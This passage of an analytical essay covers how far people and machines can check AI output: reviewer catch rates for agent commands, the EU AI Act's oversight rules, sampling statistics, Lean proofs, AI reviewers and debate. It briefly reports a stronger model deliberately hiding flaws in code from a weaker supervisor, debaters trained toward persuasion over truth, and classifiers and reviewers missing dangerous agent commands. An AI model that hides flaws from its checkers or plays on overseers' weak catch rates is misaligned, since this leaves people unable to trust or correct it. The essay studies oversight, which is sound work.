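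These results are compatible with the increase in human review that Agarwal and colleagues found, because people can review a larger share of agents' work and still become more willing to approve it. To find out whether people also miss more errors, researchers would need to plant errors in the code or trace later failures back to the reviews in which people approved the faulty code.

### What European law assumes about human oversight

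The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An ordinary coding agent normally falls outside this group, but people overseeing either kind of system need to be able to notice when it is wrong.

Article 14 of the Act requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

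These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Regulators therefore have no enforcement record that shows how they will judge whether oversight is effective.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee the algorithms. Green argues that the evidence suggests they can't, and that a human overseer can then make a faulty system seem acceptable without making it safer. He proposes requiring government agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

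The 13.6 per cent catch rate in Anthropic's study supports this criticism when people approve commands rapidly. It is weaker evidence about a trained official who has half an hour for each case. Article 14 also requires a design that allows effective oversight, which takes more than a button marked "approve", but it sets no minimum catch rate. Knowing about a risk may not be enough to make people careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70 per cent of developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. Heavier use of agents did not explain the difference.

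For systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera images, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A second person helps, but not much if both are inattentive. If each had the testers' catch rate and missed errors independently, at least one would catch 25 per cent of errors.

Anthropic advises lawmakers against requiring a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from looser rules, but its later experiment supports the advice. Article 14 doesn't require approval of every action, so a developer could try to comply by providing monitoring and a way to stop the system. Under either approach, a regulator could ask for the catch rate of the people who will oversee the system, measured at their normal workload.

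## Limiting what comes in and reading a sample

When reviewers can't read every answer carefully, an organization can accept fewer answers or have reviewers read only some of them. In both cases, people still judge whether an answer is right.

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, has chosen to accept less. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Since 1 October 2026, each person may submit only two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that before AI, the work of writing limited how many independent papers anyone could submit, and volunteer moderators restricted the few people who went far beyond that. The cap is a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

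According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received 42,000 papers in October, 4 per cent more than in September. Submissions that double in two years grow by about 3 per cent a month, so the cap had no visible effect at first, although the number might have risen further without it. Most authors probably never reach two papers a month. The cap also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors in large groups can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) predicted.

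The people the limit stops may be doing good work. Avasthi (2026) objects that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the scientific record each month. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so two mistaken rejections can prevent an author from submitting again until the next month.

### What different hurdles cost

Hurdles for authors can narrow the gap between the cost of writing and the cost of reading in different ways.

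| Hurdle | Effect on the author's costs | Whom it tends to keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI answers | Authors must write by hand or risk a penalty | People with correct AI answers, and people wrongly accused |
| Cap | None below the limit | Productive authors |
| Fee | The same charge for every submission | People with little money |
| Deposit | A loss when reviewers reject the work | People who can't spare the money even for a while |
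| Reputation threshold | A lot of work once, then nothing | Newcomers |
| Evidence of checking | Extra time for every submission | People without the means to test their work |

Reviewing cost $47 an hour in *GDPval*, and at that rate an 8-minute read costs about $6.30. Charging authors that much per submission would cover the reading, but few people would pay it to help a stranger with a programming problem. A company that expects to earn more than the fee from each submission would pay it. Authors also adapt to what the fee is based on. Naito cites research finding that after the European Patent Office introduced higher fees in 2008 for applications with many claims, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

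A deposit is easier on careful authors. Suppose authors pay $20 with each answer and lose it if a reviewer rejects the answer. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors and wrongly reject 5 per cent of correct answers, an author who is always right loses an average of $1 per answer, and one who is wrong half the time loses $6.50. But if reviewers read only one answer in ten and return the other deposits, the averages fall to 10 cents and 65 cents. When people read a smaller share of the answers, the deposit has to be larger to have the same effect, and a larger deposit excludes more people.

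A reputation threshold does little to limit volume, because anyone who has passed it can post as many AI answers as they like. Caps on answers per account work only where the site verifies who its users are, because otherwise people can open several accounts.

Requiring authors to show that they checked their work shifts some of the checking from readers to authors. On a programming site, the evidence could be a test that a reader can rerun in seconds. A pasted transcript would be weaker evidence, because a model can make one up. The Decoder reported that arXiv's computer science section requires proof of peer review for review articles and position papers. This saves arXiv's moderators time but leaves the reading to journal and conference reviewers, who are already short of time.

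arXiv also punishes authors who clearly haven't checked. CERN Courier (2026) reports that they risk a one-year suspension if there is "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a model's instruction to fill in the real numbers. Such evidence is quick to confirm once someone notices it. But experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubt that arXiv can police the rule at scale, and recent models rarely invent references anyway.

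SocArXiv, a similar site for the social sciences, tried a cruder measure. Cohen (2026), its director, writes that the site turned away most papers about AI for about three months to reduce its moderators' workload. A paper's subject is easy to recognize, but the restriction excluded good papers along with bad ones.

### What happened after AI bans

Ma and colleagues matched 15 of the Stack Exchange communities that banned AI answers with 85 similar ones that didn't, and compared how the two groups changed between November 2022 and April 2023. The bans raised the number of questions by about 13 per cent. The share of questions with an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from about 17 per cent. The number of answers per question hardly changed.

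The effects depended on how well ChatGPT could answer a community's questions. The researchers gave ChatGPT 1,612 questions posted before its release, and two annotators scored its answers against the accepted human ones. The table divides the communities at the median score.

| | ChatGPT less reliable | ChatGPT more reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Change in questions | +22% | +5% (not significant) |
| Change in share with an accepted answer within eight hours | −0.5 points (not significant) | −5.1 points |

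A ban attracted more questions in communities where ChatGPT was unreliable, without measurably slowing the answers. In communities where ChatGPT was reliable, a ban slowed the answers and didn't clearly increase the number of questions. Since models have improved so much, more communities would probably now be in the second group.

The average effect across all communities is uncertain. The communities introduced their bans at different times, and when Ma and colleagues used a method designed for staggered start dates, they found no significant effect overall. But both effects remained in communities outside science and technology.

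The slower answers also don't prove that the bans removed many good AI answers. A detector classed 3.6 per cent of the answers in the study as AI-generated, and questions received about one answer on average. Even if askers had quickly accepted all of those AI answers and nobody had replaced them, removing them would have lowered the share by less than 4 points. The 5.1-point fall therefore needs a further explanation, unless AI answers were more common in those communities or the detector missed many. Questions may have become harder to answer quickly. Outside science and technology, people wrote longer and more subjective questions after a ban, and the answers became longer too.

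In *Unraveling the Impact*, Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and Kannan compared Stack Overflow with a programming forum on Reddit. After Stack Overflow banned AI answers, its answers became longer and more complex than those on Reddit and received more upvotes. But people posted fewer questions and answers, and there seemed to be fewer first-time contributors. In a separate experiment with 440 people, contributors tried harder to show their knowledge when AI answers were not allowed.

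The extra upvotes are weak evidence of better answers, because voters tend to favor longer answers and the same voters may have had fewer answers to vote on. The fall in posts is hard to attribute to the ban, since programmers may have switched to ChatGPT from Stack Overflow faster than from Reddit. The ban was meant to reduce the number of wrong answers and the amount moderators had to read, but neither study measured whether it did.

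### How well moderators recognize AI text

A ban works only if someone can tell which answers it covers. After the dispute over detectors in 2023, Stack Exchange moderators tested how well people could do this. Eleven current moderators, two former moderators and 20 other users judged up to 40 answers each on an imitation of the site. They could see the question, the author's other posts, the relative timing and the edit history, as moderators normally can. The human answers came from communities that had closed before 2019. Most of the AI answers came from ChatGPT, Bing or Google's chatbot, and the organizers had disguised some of them, for example by adding typos.

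| Who wrote the answer | Judgements | Identified as AI-generated, with or without human editing |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 655 | 6% |
| An AI system | 525 | 73% |
| An AI system, with human editing | 98 | 64% |

Moderators did about as well as other users. A cautious moderator might act only after judging an answer purely AI-generated with a confidence of at least 4 out of 5. Under that rule, false alarms fall to 1 per cent and the share of unedited AI answers caught falls to 44 per cent.

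How these rates affect users depends on how common AI answers are. If 50 of 1,000 answers were AI-generated, close to the share that detectors found on Naver, moderators who acted on every suspicion would remove 36 AI answers and 59 human ones. Moderators who acted only on confident verdicts would remove 22 AI answers and 10 human ones. If half of the 1,000 answers were AI-generated, acting on every suspicion would remove 364 AI answers and 31 human ones. A ban therefore harms innocent authors most, relative to its benefits, where few people break it.

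The participants were volunteers, and all of them judged the same few answers, so the rates are rough. Text from newer models is probably harder to recognize. Software may not help much with short answers, since Chicago Booth reports that short passages are harder for automatic detectors to classify. The Reddit moderators interviewed for *There Has To Be a Lot That We’re Missing* (2023) had no foolproof detector and relied on rules of thumb.

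### Limiting the load without judging content

Naito proposes a way to protect reviewers that doesn't require anyone to decide whether a submission is good or who wrote it. It is meant for institutions such as patent offices and journals, where errors can do severe harm.

An institution first limits total reviewing time, for example to 100 hours a week. It chooses the limit by finding the workload at which reviewers start to make more mistakes, and it plants known errors in the work to check that the limit stays low enough. When the hours run out, the remaining work waits until the next week, so reviewers never have to rush, but the queue can still grow.

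To control the queue, each verified person gets an allowance of submissions. This alone would encourage authors to put more into each one, so the institution also estimates how much work a submission will cause. It counts features such as pages, claims and references, and divides each count by the median for past submissions. The score is

S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …,

where each x is one of these ratios and each w is its weight. With all weights at 1, a patent application with twice the usual pages, four times the usual claims and half the usual references scores 2 × 4 × 1, or 8. The short reference list doesn't offset the extra claims.

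Submissions above a threshold, or beyond a person's allowance, can still enter the queue if the author accepts a burden, which in Naito's example is a wait at an office that checks identity. The wait is two hours multiplied by the ratio of the submission's score to the threshold, so a score eight times the threshold means 16 hours. Each submission needs its own wait, so someone with 100,000 AI drafts would have to wait 100,000 times. Naito prefers requiring time to charging money because people differ far more in wealth than in how many hours they have, though a rich applicant could still pay others to wait.

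This deters people who submit large numbers of nearly worthless drafts, but not those with a lot to gain. If a submission is worth $10,000, waiting costs $30 an hour, and the score is twice the threshold, the basic wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter the author. Waiting in an office is also much harder for people who are disabled, poor or far away. Naito does not recommend the method in its current form and offers it only as proof that such a system is possible.

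Another weakness of the score is that it measures how much work a submission causes, not whether it is right, so it penalizes a long, careful paper and lets in a short, wrong one. Nobody has tested the score against actual reviewing times. In simulations with assumed growth rates, the complete system postponed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers and better tools alone. The advantage mostly disappeared if authors learned to evade the score within about six years. The limit on submissions per person was the most dependable part, as long as running it took no resources away from reviewing.

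### What a random sample can show

Reading a sample doesn't require authors to submit less. If 1 per cent of a site's answers are wrong, the chance that 300 randomly chosen ones are all correct is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5 per cent. So if people read 300 answers carefully and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. For a sample of n answers without errors, the upper limit is

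1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

This formula doesn't include the total number of answers. The total matters slightly when the sample is a noticeable part of a small collection, as the first column shows.

| 300 answers read, no errors found | 10,000 answers in total | 10 million answers in total |
|---|---|---|
| Share read | 3% | 0.003% |
| Upper limit on the error rate | 0.97% | 0.99% |
| Upper limit on the number of wrong answers | 97 | about 99,000 |
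| Reading time at 8 minutes each | 40 hours | 40 hours |

If 15 of 300 sampled answers are wrong, the site's error rate is probably between 3 and 8 per cent, however many answers the site has. Making that range half as wide requires a sample about four times as large.

The sample has to be random, so reviewers can't choose answers that look interesting or take them from the front page. The sample also describes only the collection as a whole. If one in 100 answers is about cryptography, a sample of 300 contains about three of them. To get the same 1 per cent limit for each of 20 subjects, people would have to read 6,000 answers, which takes 800 hours. A site also needs a new sample when its users switch to a different AI model, because the old sample doesn't show how often the new model is wrong.

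Reading a sample of answers measures the error rate but removes very few of the errors. On a site with 100,000 answers and an error rate of 2 per cent, a sample of 300 contains about six of the 2,000 wrong answers. The measurement helps if someone acts on it, for example by pausing new answers or warning visitors.

A sample is likely to miss rare answers that would cause serious harm. If one answer in 10,000 is that harmful, a sample of 300 has a 3 per cent chance of including any, yet a site with 10 million answers would have about 1,000 of them. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, people would have to read about 30,000 answers without finding a harmful one, which would take 4,000 hours.

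These limits also assume that reviewers notice every error they read. If they catch 60 per cent of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 shows that the error rate is below about 1.7 per cent (0.99 divided by 0.6). If the 60 per cent comes from a test in which reviewers found 18 of 30 seeded errors, the true catch rate could be as low as 42 per cent, and the limit would be 2.4 per cent. At the 13.6 per cent catch rate measured among Anthropic's testers, the limit would be about 7 per cent.

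Reading more answers won't reveal a kind of error that reviewers never notice, such as a missing safety warning. Spending longer on each answer may be better. An hour per answer comes to 300 hours for the sample, which many organizations could manage even if they could never read everything that way. Two independent readers who each catch 60 per cent of errors would together catch 84 per cent, and the limit would fall to 1.2 per cent. The gain is smaller if both tend to miss the same errors.

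### Reading the riskiest answers first

Screening answers for likely errors lets reviewers catch more errors in the same hours, but the gain depends on which errors the screen finds. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 answers are wrong and reviewers have time to read 1,000. Half of the errors are easy to spot, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of those they read. The other half are hard, and reviewers catch 40 per cent of those they read. A random 1,000 answers contain 20 errors, of which reviewers catch 12. If a risk score picks out 1,000 answers that include all 100 easy errors, reviewers catch 80 of them.

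The score and the reviewers may have correlated errors, meaning they tend to go wrong on the same items. In this example, the score misses exactly the 100 errors that people also find hard. Reviewers see that the score works well on the answers they read but learn nothing about the other 9,000. If authors stop making easy mistakes, reviewers will find fewer errors even if hard ones become more common.

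A site can guard against this by reading some low-risk answers at random. If reviewers read 300 of the remaining 9,000, each error they find stands for 30. But the 300 contain only about three of the hard errors, and reviewers catch 40 per cent of those. There is a 26 per cent chance that they find none, although half of all the site's errors are in this group.

If reviewers choose which answers to check by how much harm an error could do, they depend less on guessing which answers are wrong. A site's reviewers could read every answer about drug doses and a small share of those about text formatting, however reliable the answers look. They would still miss harmful answers on subjects that seem safe, so they also need to read a random sample.

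A site has to correct its estimate using the catch rate for errors that its risk score misses. In the example, reviewers find an average of 1.3 errors in the 300 low-risk answers they read, which scales up to 40 errors across all low-risk answers. Dividing 40 by the overall catch rate of 60 per cent gives an estimate of 67, but dividing it by the 40 per cent rate for hard errors gives the true figure of 100. To measure that lower rate, the site needs seeded errors that its risk score fails to flag.

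## Handing part of the checking to machines

A machine can check every answer, including the majority that people leave unread when they check only a sample. How much this helps reviewers depends on what they still have to judge. With a formal proof, they only have to confirm that it proves the right thing. With an AI reviewer, they have to decide whether its assessment is sound. An AI assistant is meant to make judging easier, but a person still gives the verdict.

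### Proofs that a computer can check

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999 about a problem called 3-SAT. The problem starts with a logical formula containing n variables, each true or false, and asks whether any combination of values makes the formula true. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. According to the hypothesis, the time always grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, explains that OpenAI's algorithm replaces cn with an exponent of about

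n × log log n / √(log n),

ignoring constants and smaller factors. This eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n, so the hypothesis is false.

Experts can take months to check a major proof by hand. OpenAI also published a proof written for Lean, a proof assistant. Lean's kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms, so nobody has to read the steps to know that the conclusion follows. But according to Lean's manual, Lean can't check whether the statement is the one people intended. For example, if a formal definition of "algorithm" let a single step compute anything, the hypothesis would be false for a trivial reason, and Lean would still accept the proof.

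A person therefore has to read the statement and its definitions. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Szeider reported in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* having done this, without judging the proof. The Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, but with a slightly weaker bound. The log log n in the exponent is squared, according to Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026). The weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis, but anyone who needs the sharper one has to rely on the written paper.

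Szeider also worked out that on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, the algorithm just tries every combination. No computer could store an input large enough for it to do better. The theorem is true, but it doesn't mean that computers can now solve such problems quickly.

AI-written proofs also need stricter checks than a colleague's. In ordinary use, Lean shows a tick beside a theorem even if a result it depends on is unfinished, and a separate command reveals the gap. Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same category as code designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes a file containing only the statements to prove. Comparator then checks that the submitted proof has exactly the same statements and definitions as that file, uses only permitted axioms and passes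 several independently written proof-checking kernels. The main remaining risks are a mistake in the trusted file and a bug that all the kernels share.

The larger obstacle is getting a proof into this form. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), from the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of a short proof about randomized algorithms. One step requires n^k × 2^(−n) to be less than 1, which fails for some small n. When k = 3 and n = 9, for example, it equals 729/512. People ignore such cases on paper, but Lean requires a separate argument for them. Another step relies on the fact that a computer can combine a few simple operations quickly. This is so obvious that the blog's original account left it out, but it is very complicated to formalize. Some of the papers OpenAI released in early October had no Lean proof at first.

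A proof can also be correct without teaching anyone much. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of a difficult manuscript, yet having no intuition to offer when his adviser asked for it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organize groups to understand them. Within days, two researchers had posted simpler proofs of the refutation. Lean does much of the verification for mathematicians, but they still have to work to understand the proofs.

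### Why tests and ordinary answers are harder

Programmers can also prove that a program meets a precise description of what it should do, but someone has to write the description. Most programmers rely on tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take nearly 600 years, so a test suite covers only a tiny fraction of them.

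A few tests will probably expose a mistake that affects many inputs, but they may miss a security hole that opens on one unusual input. Missing it is a serious problem because an attacker will look for that input. Tests also reflect the misunderstandings of whoever wrote them. If a model fails to account for leap years in a calendar program, it may make the same mistake in the tests.

Most answers in ordinary language have no such checker. Whether a contract clause is enforceable depends on statutes, court decisions and facts about the parties, and nobody has turned all of these into axioms. Even valid reasoning can give a wrong answer if one of the facts is wrong. Machines can check some parts, such as the arithmetic, whether a cited case exists and whether a quotation appears in it. Whether the case supports the argument is still a matter of judgement.

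You et al. describe the difference with a formula for the effective cost of checking, c/κ, where c is the cost of gathering evidence and κ, between 0 and 1, measures how decisive the evidence is. Suppose checking a proof by hand takes 100 hours and settles the question, so κ is 1 and the effective cost is 100 hours. Repeating a noisy experiment might take only 20 hours but have a κ of 0.1, for an effective cost of 200 hours. Lean reduces the hours needed to check the proof and leaves κ close to 1. A machine could also repeat the experiment faster, but each repetition would be just as inconclusive.

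You et al. want AI reviewers to produce evidence that others can check, instead of imitating human reviews or predicting scores. If a machine runs a paper's code and logs a result that contradicts the paper, a person can confirm the discrepancy without reviewing the whole paper. A score of 4 out of 10 on its own contains no specific finding to confirm.

### How good AI reviewers are

AI reviewers give opinions on work that has no formal checker. The AI conference AAAI used them on all 22,977 main-track submissions for its 2026 meeting. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied the quality of such reviews in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They had 45 scientists spend 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and the rest from three AI models, which could also open the papers'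 code and search the web. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that passed on all three counts |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human for each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79% | 36% |

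The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more likely to matter. However, each model could make at most five criticisms, while people had no limit, and it is easier to keep a short list free of trivial points. A higher percentage of GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three criteria in the scientists' ratings, but the top-rated human reviewers made more that did, 544 compared with 259.

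The limit on the number of points also restricted how many of the human reviewers' best criticisms the models made. In a later automated comparison, GPT-5.4 repeated 27 per cent of those criticisms when it could make five points and 42 per cent when it could make fifteen. The share of its points that were sound did not fall with the higher limit.

Many of the models' mistakes came from a lack of knowledge of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 flagged a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis, but physicists at CERN routinely keep that material within the collaboration. In other cases, a model flagged something as missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged an air pollution study for not correcting a known bias, although the paper described the correction and gave its equation.

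The models were better at work that people tend to skip. GPT-5.2 compared one paper's equations with its code and found that readers could not tell which version of the method the researchers had used. The scientist who assessed this criticism was impressed and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so long. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement human reviewers, not replace them.

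The results may also overstate the reliability of AI reviewers that authors can consult before submitting. Wang and colleagues warn that this can happen when a test uses a fixed set of papers and authors later adapt to the reviewer. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80 of every 100 errors, and authors run it before submitting and correct what it finds. The papers improve, but when the conference runs the same reviewer, it finds none of the remaining 20 errors. Authors could also keep rewording a claim until the reviewer no longer flags it, without fixing the error.

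### When two checkers make the same mistakes

A second checker seems an obvious remedy for the errors that the first one misses. If two checkers each miss 20 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, they both miss only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss the same items, they still miss 20 per cent together, and the second checker has added nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is

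m² + φ × m × (1 − m),

where m is the share that each misses and φ is the correlation between their misses.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 40 |
| 0.5 | 120 |
| 1 (the same items) | 200 |

An organization can measure how often two checkers miss the same errors by planting known errors in the answers they check. If each checker misses 60 of 300 planted errors, and 36 of those are the same, the joint miss rate is 12 per cent and the correlation between their misses is 0.5. Measuring how often the checkers agree on ordinary answers can't replace this test, because they also agree when both are wrong.

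Kim and colleagues looked for overlap by pairing every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism of the same paper from another. When both reviewers were AI, 21.0 per cent of these pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with 3.1 per cent when both were human. Part of this sevenfold difference arises because the AI reviews were shorter, and shorter lists give a higher percentage of matching pairs for the same level of agreement. Two identical lists of four different points produce 16 pairs, of which 4 match, or 25 per cent. Two identical lists of nine points would give 11 per cent. Allowing for the average lengths of the reviews, a criticism by one AI reviewer had on average about 0.9 matches in another AI reviewer's list, and a human criticism had about 0.3 in another human's. By that measure, AI reviewers repeated most of one another's points and overlapped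 about three times as much as people did.

The AI reviewers in the study also tended to miss the same points, which the overlap in what they found doesn't directly measure. A single AI reviewer raised 27 per cent of the points that human reviewers had made, and three together raised 46 per cent. If their misses had been independent, three would have raised about 61 per cent (1 − 0.73³). They shared misses perhaps partly because all three had to save their five criticisms for the most obvious problems. Litvak's test with planted errors also suggests shared misses, since the seven errors that no AI reviewer caught were all omissions.

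These results favour combining different kinds of checker over running similar models several times. Kim and colleagues found that replacing one of a paper's human reviewers with an AI reviewer hardly reduced the variety of criticism, whereas three AI reviewers raised only about half of the human reviewers' points. A program that runs the code differs even more from the other reviewers, because its result doesn't depend on how convincing the text is. Comparator likewise uses several kernels so that its checks differ. But a different kind of checker can still add little if it is weak. Anthropic's testers, for example, stopped only six dangerous commands that the company's permission classifier had allowed.

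### People and machines on the same task

In a randomized experiment, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) compared ways of dividing the work between people and AI. They assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce the results of published social science papers and find errors in them. Some teams worked without AI, some could use it as an assistant, and some had to let it lead with as little guidance as possible.

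Human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced results about equally often. AI-led teams had a success rate 57 percentage points lower than human-only teams. Human-only teams found the most major errors, averaging 0.7 more per team than AI-assisted teams and 1.1 more than AI-led teams.

The AI-led result is out of date, because the teams used versions of ChatGPT from 2024, and coding agents have since attempted to reproduce thousands of papers. The result for the AI-assisted teams is harder to dismiss, because they had everything the human-only teams had, plus a tool they could have ignored, and still found fewer serious errors. They may have had less time to read the code because they were asking ChatGPT questions and correcting its replies. A better model should waste less of their time, but people using it could also look less closely themselves.

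Newer models still have trouble with judgements that can't be made by running code. For *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. With so few pairs, the model's true rate could be from about 50 to 69 per cent, so it may have been no better than guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

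People disagreed with the labels on nearly one pair in four, which also shows how uncertain the labels are. A model could be right where the experts were wrong, but the test couldn't detect this. Models that can refute a famous hypothesis may therefore still be poor judges of which research is worth doing, and an organization shouldn't assume that a checker good at one is good at the other.

### Helping a person decide

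In critique, a model lists possible flaws in an answer, and a person checks each one before judging the answer. This saves time if confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. A reader might need an hour to find a wrong step in a long calculation, but only a minute to confirm it once the model points to the line.

Checking critiques still takes effort. The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues spent an average of about 7 minutes on each criticism, including the time they spent reading the paper. Three AI reviews of a paper contain about 13 criticisms, so checking them all at that pace would take an hour and a half. Also, a review that reports no flaws is reassuring only if the critic usually finds the flaws that exist.

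In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI tested models that critique computer code. The models caught more bugs than the programmers OpenAI paid to review the code, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. Programmers working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false reports.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models take turns defending opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. Training rewards the winner, which encourages each model to expose the other's mistakes.

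Suppose a model defends a wrong total with a calculation of 1,000 steps. Its opponent asks for the subtotal halfway through and says which half contains the error. They repeat this within the disputed half, and after ten rounds only one step is left, because 2^10 is just over 1,000. A judge then checks only that step.

For debate to work, the opponent must be able to find a flaw in a false answer, and the judge must find it easier to check that flaw than the whole answer. More generally, it must be harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one. This condition can fail when a long argument contains an error that neither model can locate. The honest model may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to identify the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a form of debate that overcomes this problem under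 certain mathematical assumptions, including that small errors in the models' probability estimates don't change the outcome much. Real arguments may not satisfy these assumptions.

Early experiments with debate were encouraging when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people to answer questions about stories they couldn't read. Debates between models that could quote the story raised their accuracy from 60 to 88 per cent. But a judge who can't see the story benefits from almost any reliable quotation. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. When the judge already had all the information, debate gave no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. A reviewer who has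 the whole answer is closer to that second case.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, in which people judged disputed factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which they already had opinions. Judges who heard two AI models argue were about 10 per cent more accurate overall than those who consulted a single AI adviser. The benefit was larger for people with mainstream views than for sceptics. The comparison shows that an opponent helps when an adviser may be arguing for the wrong side, but it does not show that debate beats careful research by the judge.

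Results are less favourable when the model under supervision is much more capable than its supervisor. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels and colleagues, used four games to rate models of different strengths in the same way as chess players, then estimated how often supervision would succeed if the supervised model was rated 400 points above its supervisor. The estimate was 52 per cent for debate but only 10 per cent for spotting a flaw that the stronger model had deliberately hidden in code. Success fell further as the gap widened. These estimates come from curves fitted to game results, and real supervisors could have better tools, but the findings do not support the idea that a weak checker can oversee a model of any strength.

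Debaters also learn from the judge's verdicts, so training could make them more persuasive instead of more truthful, as it did with the models that Wen and colleagues trained on human approval. The opposing debater is supposed to prevent this. Researchers can test whether it does by measuring how often the judge picks the wrong side on questions with known answers, before and after training.

### Checking the checkers

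If another model checks an AI reviewer, someone still has to check that model. Kim and colleagues tested AI models as judges of the criticisms, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists about correctness 88 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent between two scientists. But most of the criticisms were correct, so two scientists who gave the same mix of verdicts without looking at the criticisms would have agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Comparisons with human verdicts therefore need enough examples of the rarer kind, in this case the wrong criticisms.

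A small number of careful human judgements can still make a machine's results much more useful. To measure the overlap between reviewers, Kim and colleagues had 65,704 pairs of criticisms to compare, far too many to read. They labelled 164 by hand and had GPT-5.4 judge all of them. On the labelled pairs, the model recognized 87.1 per cent of the matches and 96.8 per cent of the non-matches. They then corrected its totals with a standard formula:

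true share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the rate for matches and specificity the rate for non-matches. If the model flags 6 per cent of the pairs, the corrected share is (0.06 − 0.032)/0.839, or about 3.3 per cent, and slightly more than half of the flags would be false alarms. If it flags 21 per cent, the corrected share is also about 21 per cent, because false alarms and missed matches nearly cancel out.

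The rarer the thing a machine looks for, the more the result depends on the labelled examples. The reported rates are consistent with 3 false alarms among 94 non-matching pairs, so the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 9 per cent. Across that range, the overlap would be between zero and about 6 per cent for human reviewers and between roughly 15 and 23 per cent for AI reviewers, so the finding that AI reviewers overlap more still holds.

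A website could calibrate an AI checker in a similar way. Suppose it has 100,000 answers and the checker flags 6,000 as wrong. People carefully read 150 of the flagged answers, chosen at random, and find that 90 are wrong, which suggests 3,600 errors among the flagged answers. They also read 300 of the other 94,000 and find 3 errors, which suggests that the checker missed about 940. By these estimates, the checker catches about 79 per cent of the errors. At 8 minutes per answer, the reading takes 60 hours.

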